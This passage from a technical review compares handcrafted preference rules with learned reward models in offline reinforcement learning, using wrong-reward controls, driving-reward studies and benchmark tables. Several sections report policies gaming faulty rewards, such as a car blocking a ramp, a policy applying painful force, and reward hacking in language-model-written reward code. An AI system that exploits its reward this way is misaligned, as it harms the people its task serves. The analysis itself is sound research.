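When a zero reward does as well as the true one, comparing a handcrafted signal with a learned reward model tests neither. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) makes a theoretical version of this point. It splits the gap between the learned policy and the best one into a part determined by the logged data and a part that depends on uncertainty about the reward, and better labels can reduce only the second part.

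Hejna and colleagues' comparison of CPL with fitted rewards shows what a control can reveal. The last column adds the best score that Li and colleagues obtained with IQL and a wrong reward:

| Log | Fitted reward | CPL | Best wrong reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium-expert | 99.9 | 109.2 | 106.2 (zero) |
| Walker, medium-replay | 71.6 | 48.3 | 15.5 (zero) |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 88.6 | 109.1 | 94.5 (negated) |
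| Hopper, medium-replay | 60.2 | 72.4 | 16.5 (zero) |

The comparison is rough, because Li and colleagues deleted the falls and tuned their settings on true scores. Still, the two medium-expert logs are a poor test of a fitted reward's quality, since wrong rewards scored higher on them. On the two medium-replay logs, every method did far better than a wrong reward, so the labels clearly mattered. CPL scored highest on one of these logs and the fitted reward on the other.

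The Hopper medium-expert row also shows why testing only one wrong reward is not enough. IQL scored 52.8 with zero rewards and 94.5 with negated rewards, so a zero-reward control alone would have made the log look much more sensitive to reward than it is.

Li and colleagues recommend evaluating offline algorithms with wrong rewards as well as true ones, and suggest estimating the strength of a log's bias from the worst of the three wrong-reward scores:

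$$\text{estimated bias}=\frac{J_{\text{best}}}{\max\left(J_{\text{best}}-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{random}},J_{\text{negated}}),\,0\right)}$$

If the best return is 100, ATAC's scores give ratios of 100/8.5, or about 12, for Hopper's medium log and 100/59, or about 1.7, for HalfCheetah's medium-expert log. These ratios measure whether every wrong reward works. The best wrong-reward score, which Shin and colleagues use in their formula, matters more for comparing preference methods, because a single uninformative signal that does well is enough to explain a method's success.

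Given the problems above, a fair comparison between a handcrafted signal and a learned reward model would need the following:

1. Train the same algorithm on the same log with true, zero, random and negated rewards, and also clone the log.
2. Treat the ends of runs identically every time. If one version deletes the falls, all of them should.
3. For a method that trains directly on preferences, shuffle or reverse the labels, since there is no reward to replace.
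4. Tune every version equally, and choose settings by a procedure that would still be possible without the true reward.
5. Report how far each method exceeds the best result from a wrong signal, over enough training runs to tell the difference from noise.

PREFINE's results include something close to such a control. Its reference policy, cloned from the same logs without regard to cost, broke the safety limit on every task. Imitating high-reward runs was therefore not enough to make a policy safe, and the cost rule added useful information.

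## What a rule-based preference cannot express

PREFINE's cost threshold made its policies safer than imitation alone did, but one threshold captures little of what people may want from a trip. Suppose the van company sets a cost limit of 40 and compares three trips:

| Trip | Reward | Cost | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 39 | Yes |
| B | 60 | 2 | Yes |
| C | 95 | 41 | No |

The rule ranks A and B above C but leaves A and B unranked, treating them as equally safe even though A's cost is nearly twenty times B's. Its preference for A over C is also just as strong as its preference for a trip with a cost of 2 over one with a cost of 400, even though the costs of A and C differ by only 2.

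A safety manager who wants the lowest possible cost would rank the trips B, A, C. A dispatcher who wants the highest reward within the limit would rank them A, B, C. The rule cannot express either order because it cannot rank A against B, so it gives both people the same labels. An engineer who knows that the recorded costs are accurate only to within 3 points might see no real difference in safety between A and C and prefer C for its extra 5 points of reward, but the rule ranks A above C.

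A threshold gives one yes-or-no answer per trip, so eight trips allow 2⁸, or 256, patterns of answers, which provide at most 8 bits of information. A full ranking of eight trips is one of 8!, or 40,320, possible orders, which is about 15.3 bits. For 120 trips, a threshold provides at most 120 bits and a full ranking about 660. The threshold reaches its maximum only when about half the trips are over the limit. If one trip in ten is over the limit, eight trips provide 3.8 bits on average.

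Extra thresholds recover much of this. Limits at 10, 40 and 100 would sort the trips into four grades and put B above A. Comparisons between four grades can distinguish up to 46,875 orderings of eight trips, or 15.5 bits, which is slightly more than a full ranking because the orderings can include ties. But more information helps only if it concerns what the company wants. Ranking the three trips by cost gives B, A, C, the reverse of their ranking by reward.

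### Magnitude, context and personal differences

Even a full ranking leaves out how much better one option is than another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) gives the example of two language models that answer three prompts. Model B gives the better answer to two of them, but on the third, model A fixes a critical medical error. B wins more often, although A is far more useful overall. The paper proves that no method restricted to such better-or-worse labels can systematically select the model people prefer. It proposes asking people to divide a fixed budget among the prompts to show how much they value each improvement.

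Preference labels from both people and rules show which option is better but not by how much. Inconsistencies in people's answers give some information about the size of the difference, which a written rule's labels lack. That information may be unreliable, though, since *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* finds that the Bradley-Terry model's hidden assumptions about magnitude do not match real data.

A cost limit does not specify how much reward to give up for more safety, and the cost itself can hide a trade-off between different kinds of unsafe behavior. If a second of speeding and a near miss with a cyclist each add 1 to the cost, they count as equally bad.

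The rule also ignores context, so a cost of 39 from speeding on an empty motorway gets the same label as a cost of 39 from speeding past a school. The company can write a stricter limit for schools, but only if somebody thinks to do so. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists passengers, cyclists, residents, manufacturers and regulators among those with a stake in how a car drives. The right balance between their interests can differ by region, so the paper suggests writing several reward functions or giving one function the context as an input.

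People in the same situation can also want different things. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained policies to give insulin in a simulation of type 1 diabetes. Larger policies reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, their treatment cost more overall. One patient may be willing to pay for the lower risk and another may be unable to, so a single rule would be wrong for one of them.

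A rule-based preference also doesn't show which steps were to blame. Trip A's cost could come from one near miss or from 39 brief moments of speeding. A person can point to the moment or give a reason, as in Hwang and colleagues' method, but a rule can do so only if the log records where each cost arose.

### Driving rewards that favour a crash

A rule is a proxy for what the company wants, and it can be a bad one. The best evidence comes from hand-written numerical rewards. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. For nine of them, they could estimate the return of an imaginary trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and compare it with the return of staying parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the trip that ended in a crash the higher return.

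Knox and colleagues then calculated how often a car could crash before it would score higher by staying parked under each reward function. If staying parked is worth 0, a completed 10-kilometre trip 100 and a crash halfway −100, driving breaks even at one crash per 15 kilometres. To require 100,000 kilometres per crash, the designer would have to set the crash value to about −1,000,000. Under even the strictest of the nine reward functions, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States and still score higher than staying parked. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply.

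A preference rule avoids some of these faults. If it ranks any trip without a collision above any trip with one, the parked car ranks above the crash, and nobody has to choose the size of a penalty. But this rule does not rank a safe delivery above staying parked. It also cannot express how much risk of a crash is acceptable, because it compares only finished trips.

A rule that ranks trips by a score has all the faults of that score. If the company labelled its log with one of those seven reward functions, crashes would become preferred examples. Thirteen of the 19 publications used rewards for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A rule that prefers trips with fewer lane changes has the same problem, because it would count against a van that changed lanes to move away from an unpredictable pedestrian. If the designer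 leaves out a goal, such as passenger comfort, neither a reward nor a rule will reflect it.

Pan and colleagues classified such faults and measured their effects. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulations and trained policies of different sizes on them. Some rewards had the right goals but the wrong weights. Others measured a goal in the wrong way, or in only part of the area that mattered. In one simulation, the designer wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller policies merged their car onto a highway, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp so that the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average commute time because the car on the ramp was stuck.

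The true reward fell as policies became more capable in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly. The fall occurred with only one of the four rewards that had wrong weights, but with four of the five that had a wrong measure or too narrow a scope. Nine chosen cases cannot establish a general pattern, but this one is a concern for preference rules, because they can do without weights between goals but still need a measure and a scope. If the company's map has speed limits only for main roads, a van that speeds through side streets will receive a low penalty.

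In most of the cases Pan and colleagues studied, the faulty reward was positively correlated with the true one, even when the trained policy exploited the difference between them. A rule that matches people's preferences on most logged trips may therefore still produce a bad policy. However, Pan and colleagues trained online, and offline methods that keep a policy close to the log would limit how far it could exploit that difference.

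### Experts who tuned rewards by trial and error

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studied how experts come to write bad rewards. In a survey of 24 practitioners, 92 per cent had used trial and error for their latest reward function. The main experiments used a small grid task called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent becomes thirsty at random and can eat only when it is not thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. A reward function in this task is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

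Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 reordered the functions' ranking almost completely, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order. They found similarly weak correlations when they changed the learning rate, and in most comparisons between algorithms. How well a reward works with one setup may therefore be a poor predictor of how well it works with another.

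They then gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, an hour each to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. Fifty-three per cent submitted a reward that failed to encode the task, because the best policy under that reward was not the best policy for the task when food and water were in opposite corners.

Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 (68 per cent) had overfitted, meaning that a reward they had tried and dropped did clearly better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant dropped a reward that scored 138,092 and submitted one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm. This test is easy to fail because one dropped reward doing better with one algorithm is enough, and because Booth and colleagues ran the algorithms with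 their own settings instead of the participant's.

Participants thought aloud as they worked, and 83 per cent set rewards by judging how good each state was. One participant gave 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty, and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. But because rewards add up over time, the best policy under these numbers is to stand at the water and drink forever.

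A preference rule for whole runs, such as "more fed steps are better", avoids this mistake because nobody has to assign numbers that add up. The mistake can return when a rule compares short clips, since a clip of an agent drinking looks better than one of an agent getting thirsty on its way to the food. Rules can also be overfitted to an algorithm. If the company tried limits of 35, 40 and 45 and kept the one that trained best with its current algorithm, that limit might not suit the next algorithm. Booth and colleagues tested only numerical rewards in a single small task, so it is not known how often either problem affects preference rules.

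### Inspecting and testing a rule

The best defense of written rules is that people can find their faults before training. Knox and colleagues' test needs only two imaginary trips and some arithmetic. The company could also apply its rule to the log and ask drivers about a sample of the resulting labels. If the drivers kept preferring trips like C to trips like A, the company would know that the limit was too sharp. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a metric for this check that measures how well a reward function's preferences agree with a person's. The paper warns that the result can mislead if the person's answers do not reflect what they want.

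Tien and colleagues' learned reward for the spinning robot arm was much harder to check than a written rule, because its fault was inside a neural network. An engineer reading a written rule could have seen the velocity term and asked why it was there.

People can miss an error even when it is visible in a rule. The driving rewards that favoured a crash, for example, appeared in published research. Engineers can also run the parked-car test on a learned reward model, but with a short rule they can work out the result for every possible trip, including ones nobody thought to test.

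*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants in the situations the designer had in mind. The method infers which true objectives could have led to that reward and plans cautiously in new situations. For the vans, a limit of 40 chosen from summer trips would be only weak evidence of what the designer wants on ice. This makes a written reward safer to use, but it brings back an estimation step.

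### Limits of a single score

A learned reward model can learn distinctions that nobody wrote down, but it must still give every trip a single score. Suppose the company softens its rule so that the higher reward wins when two costs are within 4 points of each other, and the lower cost wins otherwise. Add a trip D with a reward of 85 and a cost of 36. C now beats A, A beats D, and D beats C. No scores can reproduce this cycle, because C would have to score higher than itself. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the three labels gives all three trips the same score. The cycle also leaves the company without a best trip, so it would do better to find such cycles with a program and repair the rule.

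Other preferences are consistent but still cannot be expressed by a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney et al., 2021) describes a grid in which an agent may choose any of four directions but must then keep moving that way. If the state is only the agent's position, no Markov reward makes all four acceptable policies better than every other policy.

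A similar task for the van shows why. It must cross a river to reach a warehouse and return by a different bridge. Let r be the reward for the outward crossing and r′ the reward for the return, with N and S for the north and south bridges. The two good trips together earn the same as the two bad ones:

$$[r(N)+r'(S)]+[r(S)+r'(N)]=[r(N)+r'(N)]+[r(S)+r'(S)]$$

No choice of rewards can therefore rank both good trips above both bad trips. A written rule can express this preference by favoring trips that use both bridges, but direct training can lose the distinction again. Contrastive preference learning adds up the log-probabilities of single actions, so the same equation holds with log-probabilities in place of rewards.

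Adding the outward bridge to the state solves the problem in both cases. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) stresses that the limits found by Abel and colleagues apply to rewards that use the same states as the environment. It also discusses their example of two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches, so no reward could tell them apart. For small, fully known environments, Abel and colleagues provide an efficient algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or shows that none exists. Under nearly all the conditions they tested, some randomly chosen tasks had no such reward.

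Another solution is to use several scores. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that a set of rewards, kept separate, can characterise any set of deterministic policies. For the bridges, one score could count north crossings and another south crossings, and the company would require one of each.

### Ordered goals

The dispatcher's order A, B, C comes from a written rule with two steps, which applies the cost limit first and compares rewards second. No weighted sum of cost and reward can produce this order, because A beats B only if one point of cost cancels fewer than 0.81 points of reward, and A beats C only if it cancels more than 2.5.

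Under a strict priority, any reduction in cost outweighs any gain in reward, which gives the safety manager's order B, A, C. A large enough w reproduces that order for these three trips, but *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) notes that no single number can preserve a strict priority between two goals when both can vary continuously.

*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds priorities into offline training. In its driving example, avoiding collisions comes first, obeying traffic rules second, and comfort or fuel economy last. The method trains one policy in phases, first reducing the most important cost, then reducing the next while keeping the first within its limit, and finally raising the reward. The paper reports fewer violations and better task performance than existing constrained methods on tasks from the DSRL benchmark.

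The priority is less strict in training than in the definition. In the reward phase, the method gives more weight to logged actions with a high value of

$$A^r(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{\beta_r}A^c(s,a)$$

where A^r and A^c are the estimated advantages for reward and cost, and β_r controls how sharply the weights differ. The multiplier λ grows while the estimated cost is over the limit. This is an exchange rate again, though one that adjusts during training. The method also needs a recorded reward and cost for every step. The company could write the same priorities as preferences with less data, by comparing collisions first, then traffic violations, then delivery times.

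*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) combines a threshold, given by a safe or unsafe label on each trajectory, with people's finer comparisons of pairs. For the van, the labels would place A and B within the limit and C outside it, and the comparisons could rank B above A. The method fits a cost function to the labels and the comparisons. This recovers the order within each group, but the fitted costs can be wrong.

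### Reward code from language models

Language models can now write reward functions as program code, which people can read. Sun, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *PROF*, use this for offline data and choose among the functions with a written preference rule:

1. A language model reads a description of the task and writes five reward functions.
2. The rule grades each function by how consistently it puts one expert run ahead of the other runs in the log and ahead of 10,000 copies of the expert run with added noise.
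3. The language model compares the best- and worst-graded functions and writes five revised versions of the best one.
4. After one or two rounds of revision, the top-graded function relabels the log, and Implicit Q-Learning trains a policy on it.

On nine locomotion logs, the generated code led to a total score of 724.8, compared with 692.4 for the benchmark's true reward. A baseline that gave all the unlabelled data the lowest reward scored 495.1, so the generated code added useful information. The van company might not do as well, because Sun and colleagues chose the expert run by its true return, and the language model may have seen the reward code for these well-known tasks during its own training.

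Their grading rule is also crude, since it checks only that one run comes first and leaves the order of the others to the language model. Revision after the first one or two rounds lowered the scores, which Sun and colleagues attribute to limited information and a risk of reward hacking.

A reward written as readable code can still produce unwanted behaviour. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six methods in which a language model writes a reward, trains a policy online and revises the code after seeing the results. On a benchmark of simulated humanoid robots, nine of 67 learned policies earned more than 75 per cent of the hand-written reference reward, and raters judged all nine unnatural. Two scripted policies earned about as much by hopping while facing backwards or by rocking in place, which showed that the reference reward itself was at fault.

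In an itch-scratching task, one policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. It scored low on the benchmark's separate measure of human preferences. Only two people rated the videos, both of whom had written the study, and excessive force is hard to see on video. A simple limit on contact force would have marked that run as unsafe, but someone would have had to think of writing one.

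## Tasks in which learned reward models have helped

A handcrafted rule covers only what its author thought of. A person comparing two driving recordings can object to jerky steering even if they hadn't thought of it beforehand, but they have time to watch only a small part of the log. A reward model trained on that person's comparisons can score the rest.

Suppose the van company has labels for 100 pairs of clips from several thousand trips. Contrastive preference learning would train on those clips alone. With a reward model, the company could also use the unlabelled trips. If the model's estimates are good enough, stitching can join parts of those trips into behaviour that no single trip contains.

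A reward model can also remain useful after the policy trained on it is outdated. Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) point out in *TROFI* that video games often change daily during production, so developers have to retrain their agents but can reuse the reward model.

### How OPRL chooses its questions

Shin and colleagues designed OPRL for a labeller who answers only a few questions:

1. The labeller compares a few random pairs of segments from the log. OPRL fits seven reward networks to the answers, each from a different random start.
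2. OPRL draws new pairs at random and checks which segment each network scores higher. If a fraction p of the networks favour the first segment, the disagreement is p(1 − p). A split of four against three gives 0.24, and a unanimous choice gives 0.
3. The labeller compares the pair with the most disagreement, and OPRL trains the networks again. This step repeats for several rounds.
4. OPRL relabels the log and trains a policy offline, usually with AWR.

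They also tried choosing the pair with the highest expected information gain, which accounts for each network's confidence. If one network gives the first segment a 95 per cent chance of winning and another gives it 5 per cent, the answer should provide about 0.71 bits of information about which network is right. If both give it 50 per cent, the answer provides none.

The labels in these benchmark results came from true returns. Scores are scaled so that a policy trained on the true reward gets 100 and a random policy gets 0. The last column gives the score, on the same scale, for the better of the two trivial rewards, which are zero and the log's average reward.

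| Log | Random pairs | Ensemble disagreement | Better trivial reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D, umaze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 13 |
| Maze2D, medium | 71.6 | 86.4 | −11 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 96.1 | 113.7 | 80 |
| Traffic merging, random | 110.1 | 89.0 | −73 |
| Kitchen, complete | 79.6 | 105.0 | 75 |

The maze results are the most convincing. On umaze, the policy reached 93.5 per cent of true-reward performance with five random pairs and five rounds of one question each, while a trivial reward reached only 13 per cent. The HalfCheetah score of 113.7 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because AWR with the true reward earned a return of only 11 from that log, compared with about 4,100 from the medium log, so the robot still hardly runs.

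The case for choosing pairs by disagreement is much weaker. Shin and colleagues write that it beat random pairs on all five tasks, but in their table it did worse on traffic merging. Each score averages three training runs, and a few bad runs account for much of the gap on the mazes. When the middle run gets two thirds of the weight in the average, disagreement leads by 96.2 to 89.5 on umaze and by only 91.4 to 90.6 on the medium maze. When Shin and colleagues replaced AWR with Conservative Q-Learning, disagreement scored 54.8 on umaze, compared with 87.0 for random pairs.

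In later experiments on the robot-arm logs that Choi and colleagues built, OPRL averaged 42.5 per cent success with 500 labels, against 40.4 per cent for an ordinary fitted reward. In OPRIDE's tests on seven robot-arm tasks, Yang and colleagues found that choosing queries by disagreement did slightly worse than choosing them at random, 56.8 against 58.1, with everything else kept the same.

### Behaviours missing from the log

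In the more distinctive experiments, policies learned behaviours that no single logged trajectory showed from start to finish. In an open maze, the recorded ball only travelled between random points. One author compared pairs of clips and preferred those in which the ball moved counter-clockwise, and the trained policy then circled the maze indefinitely. The reward model scored positions and velocities, so it could favour short counter-clockwise movements within the recorded trips. The policy completed a full orbit by following the favoured movement at each point.

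Shin and colleagues also taught the ball to trace a "Z" and a digital "2", and to stay near the top of the maze. In another maze, 25 questions chosen by disagreement were enough for the ball to reach its goal by a longer route that avoided a forbidden region. Shin and colleagues show these results as plots of sample paths, without success rates.

They measured performance in CartPole, where a cart moves along a track with a pole hinged to it. The log held 1,000 runs of random actions, each 200 steps long. These are the average numbers of steps on which each behaviour occurred:

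| Behaviour | Random log | OPRL policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pole balanced, cart in view | 23 | 111 |
| Pole spinning clockwise, cart in view | 71 | 128 |
| Pole spinning counter-clockwise, cart in view | 72 | 190 |

With a zero reward, AWR only imitates the logged behavior, so the rise from 23 to 111 probably comes from the labels, although Shin and colleagues did not train a zero-reward control. They say a "supervisor" gave the preferences for CartPole and the forbidden region, but not whether this was a person or a program.

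None of these tasks shows that a reward model was necessary. A step counted as balanced if the pole was within 24 degrees of upright and the cart was within 2.4 units of the centre, and an engineer could have used that check as a reward. Counter-clockwise motion also has a short formula. With x and y measured from the centre of the maze, x times the vertical velocity minus y times the horizontal velocity is positive when the ball moves counter-clockwise. But the experiments show that comparisons can replace such formulas when nobody writes them.

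### Labels from six people

In a pilot study, six volunteers each compared 100 pairs of clips to train a policy to move the ball to a goal in the medium maze. Shin and colleagues pooled the 600 answers and used OPRL to select 15 of them. The resulting policy scored 122.6, compared with 134.6 for a policy trained on the true reward. On the same log, a random policy scored 44.8 and a policy trained with zero reward scored 34.5. The human labels therefore closed about 87 per cent of the gap between the random policy and the one trained on the true reward, almost the same as the simulated labels.

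Fifteen random answers from the same pool did equally well, with a score of 122.5. With a separate policy trained on each person's answers, random selection did slightly better on average, 119.8 against 117.3. Shin and colleagues suggest that selecting by disagreement needs a larger pool, which fits their results on the full log. All six people also taught the ball to orbit the open maze, again judged from plots.

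### Rewards that depend on what happened next

An ordinary reward model can give an action credit for a lucky outcome. Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* with a choice between two actions. A gamble leads to a good state 10 per cent of the time and a bad state otherwise, while a safe action always leads to a neutral state. In three of the four labelled comparisons, the preferred option is a gamble that led to the good state. A reward model can fit those preferences by giving a high reward to gambling itself.

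Their method, hindsight preference learning (HPL), separates the action from its outcome:

1. An encoder network compresses the steps that follow each action into a short code, z. Using the whole unlabelled log, HPL also learns which codes are likely to follow a given state and action.
2. HPL fits a reward r(s, a, z) to the preference labels. Gambling can now have a high reward when the outcome is good and a low one when it is bad.
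3. To relabel the log, HPL samples N likely futures for each recorded step and averages their rewards:

$$r(s,a)\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}r(s,a,z_i)$$

If gambling earns a reward of 5 with probability 0.1 and −5 with probability 0.9, its average reward is 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 5 = −4, well below the safe action's reward of 0. The ordinary model overrated the gamble in almost half of 500 training runs, while HPL consistently gave the safe action the higher reward. Both methods predicted every preference label correctly in all runs, so the difference again did not show up in accuracy.

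People provided the labels for the walking and hopping logs. The table compares HPL with inverse preference learning (IPL), which fits a value function to the labels without a separate reward model. The last column repeats Li and colleagues' best wrong-reward scores for comparison.

| Log | Ordinary fitted reward | HPL | IPL | Best wrong reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 64.3 | 83.0 | 56.1 | 16.5 |
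| Hopper, medium-expert | 86.3 | 104.0 | 67.8 | 94.5 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 69.5 | 64.1 | 42.3 | 15.5 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 90.8 | 108.9 | 106.1 | 106.2 |

HPL averaged 90.0 over the four logs, against 77.7 for the ordinary reward. But most of that gain came from the two medium-expert logs, where wrong rewards also do well. On the two medium-replay logs, where the reward clearly matters, HPL scored 18.7 points higher than the ordinary reward on one and 5.4 lower on the other.

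On two logs of a hand turning a pen, training with the ordinary reward scored 14.1 and 13.8, while imitating the preferred segments scored 36.4 and 31.1. HPL scored 70.9 on the first log but only 33.1 on the second, slightly above imitation. In other implementations, methods without a reward model scored higher. An and colleagues' direct method, DPPO, averaged 75.7 on the pen task, and Sestini and colleagues scored 99.1 on the second log by cloning all of it. HPL's lead over other reward models is therefore weak evidence that the task needs a reward model.

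Gao and colleagues also tested tasks that paired labelled clips from one policy with an unlabelled log from another. HPL did better than the other methods on most of them. It uses the log that the policy will train on to learn which outcomes are likely, so a biased sample of labelled clips should distort its rewards less.

### Step weights from a demonstration

A second way of improving credit assignment uses one recording of the task done well. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that an ordinary reward model gave almost the same reward to every step of a segment, even when only a few steps mattered. Their method, SPW, measures the distance d from each step to the most similar step in the demonstration and turns the distances into weights:

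$$w_t=\frac{e^{-d_t/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{-d_k/\tau}},\qquad R(\sigma)=\sum_t w_t\,r_\psi(s_t,a_t)$$

The weighted sum R(σ) then replaces the plain sum of rewards in the Bradley-Terry model. The temperature τ controls how much the weights differ. In a two-step segment with distances of 0.2 and 1.6, a temperature of 0.7 gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the label mostly affects the reward of the first step. A very high temperature makes the weights equal, which restores the ordinary model.

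The tests used eight tasks from Choi and colleagues' robot-arm logs. These are average success rates, in per cent:

| Method | 100 labels | 200 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fitted reward | 45.3 | 42.5 |
| OPRL | 46.2 | 50.4 |
| IPL, no reward model | 23.9 | 29.5 |
| LiRE, reward fitted to ranked lists | 54.2 | 56.1 |
| SPW, with one demonstration | 61.8 | 68.7 |

SPW had a demonstration that the other methods in this table lacked, so Gao and colleagues also tested the demonstration alone. One control used similarity to the demonstration directly as the reward, which amounts to a handwritten rule. On a sweeping task, this rule succeeded 54.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50.0 per cent for SPW with 100 labels and 74.8 per cent for SPW with 200. On opening a drawer, closing a box and pulling a lever, it succeeded less than 2 per cent of the time, so similarity alone could not replace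 the labels.

Another control used a rule to add labels marking the demonstration as preferable to ordinary trajectories. With 100 other labels, this control reached 68.0 per cent on sweeping and beat SPW, but with 200 it fell to 39.2 per cent. Gao and colleagues suspect that the rule's labels conflicted with the real preferences.

The reported comparisons do not include a zero-reward score, but Choi and colleagues had measured one of about 25 per cent for sweeping an object into a hole. With 200 labels, the ordinary reward model only matched that score, while SPW reached 64.4 per cent. With 200 labels from experienced human annotators, SPW reached 70.0 per cent on this task and 56.4 per cent on closing a box. Preference Transformer, a more elaborate reward model, reached 39.2 and 19.2 per cent on the same two tasks with human labels.

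The weighting has a drawback for learning from mistakes. If a van's trajectory loses a comparison because the van braked late once, and the demonstration contains nothing similar, SPW gives that step a low weight, so the label mostly lowers the reward of steps that resemble good driving.

### How few labels can suffice

TROFI takes a ranking of whole trajectories, fits a reward model to shorter clips from them, and trains a policy on the log relabelled with that reward. On 12 locomotion logs, the average score was 80.0 when all the trajectories were ranked and 80.3 when a random 5 per cent were. For one of the robots, 5 per cent was ten trajectories, which form 45 pairs, and each pair can yield many shorter clips.

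Sestini and colleagues derived these rankings from true returns. In controls with the same offline algorithm, the true reward averaged 82.7, a constant reward about 36 and random rewards 25, while cloning averaged 49. The rankings therefore carried useful information on these logs. On one HalfCheetah log, swapping a fifth of the ranked trajectories lowered the score only from 92.5 to 90.0.

The video-game experiment in the TROFI paper is much less informative, because almost any method that stayed close to the logged data would have looked successful. The agent had to cross a simulated city, which could involve riding a lift, crossing a bridge and shooting through a wall. TROFI scored 34.5 and training with the true reward scored 34.4, but cloning scored 33.8 and a constant reward 33.1.

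On some logs, TROFI scored higher than training on the true reward that had produced its rankings, for example 80.3 versus 59.3 on Hopper's medium log. The rankings contain no information beyond the true returns, so the advantage must come from training. Sestini and colleagues found that the learned rewards made long-run values easier to estimate in such cases. On a HalfCheetah log, rescaling the true reward also improved the policy, so a reward model is not the only way to get this benefit.

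OPRIDE, from Yang and colleagues, used only ten labels per task and compared its policies with ones trained on zero, random and negated rewards:

| Task | Best wrong reward | OPRL | Preference Transformer | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee-push | 7.6 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 59.4 |
| Disassemble | 16.8 | 8.4 | 6.0 | 26.6 |
| Hammer | 46.1 | 16.4 | 30.2 | 50.3 |
| Push | 57.5 | 10.6 | 16.7 | 59.1 |
| Push-wall | 81.9 | 7.4 | 74.8 | 102.2 |
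| Soccer | 44.0 | 34.3 | 51.3 | 45.4 |
| Sweep | 29.0 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 78.5 |

OPRIDE beat the best wrong reward on every task, but by less than five points on hammer, push and soccer. Its large gains were on coffee-push, push-wall and sweep. With the same ten labels, OPRL and Preference Transformer each scored lower than training with a zero reward on six of the seven tasks. A reward model fitted to too few labels can therefore be worse than no reward model, because it steers the policy away from logged behaviour that already worked fairly well.

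### Controls and direct training

The experiments differ in how well they separate the contribution of the reward model from that of the log.

| Method | Source of the labels | Uninformative or simple control | Direct method compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPRL | True returns on benchmarks; people for the orbit and the pilot study | Zero and average reward on benchmarks | None |
| HPL | People for locomotion and hand tasks; true returns for robot-arm tasks | Imitation of preferred segments | IPL |
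| SPW | Apparently simulated in the main tests; people on two tasks | Cloning, and similarity to the demonstration | IPL |
| TROFI | True returns | Constant and random reward, and cloning | None |
| OPRIDE | No annotators described in the main text | Zero, random and negated reward on seven tasks | None |

Only HPL and SPW were compared with a direct method, and both beat it on average. The broadest comparison is still by Choi and colleagues, who found that an ordinary reward model beat both direct methods, IPL and DPPO, on average with 500 labels. The results were similar with 1,000 labels, with the reward model averaging 43.8 per cent, IPL 29.9 and DPPO 15.8.

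Although the ordinary reward model did better on average, IPL beat it on three of the eight tasks with 500 labels. One of these was pressing a button, where IPL succeeded 34.7 per cent of the time and the reward model 9.6 per cent.

LiRE, which did better than both on that task, gets more from each label by building ranked lists. It compares a new segment with one in the middle of a list, then with one in the middle of the remaining half, and so on until it finds the segment's place. Each label yields about 11 preference pairs on average. LiRE also makes the predicted probability of preferring a segment proportional to its return, whereas Bradley-Terry uses the exponential of the return. In a lever-pulling task, success rose from 50.5 per cent to 57.9 per cent with the lists alone, 70.2 per cent with the new formula alone, and 95.7 per cent with both.

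The ranked lists that LiRE uses take almost no effort to build when the labels come from a handwritten scoring rule, so LiRE is a useful comparison for methods that train directly on handcrafted labels.

### What the successes have in common

Reward models helped most when the log contained varied behaviour, as Li and colleagues' medium-replay results would suggest. The maze logs recorded trips to many destinations, CartPole's log consisted of random actions, and the robot-arm logs used for the LiRE and SPW results included much of what an agent did while it was still learning. Yang and colleagues attribute OPRIDE's lead over wrong rewards to logs in which only 5 per cent of the data came from a noisy scripted expert.

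A simple rule might also miss the goals in these tasks, though the evidence for this condition is weaker. The maze and CartPole goals have short formulas. Box closing and lever pulling are better examples because rewarding similarity to a successful run failed on both, although the benchmark's designers had already written rewards that work. The box-closing test with human annotators is closest to the case of a company that has people's judgements but no formula.

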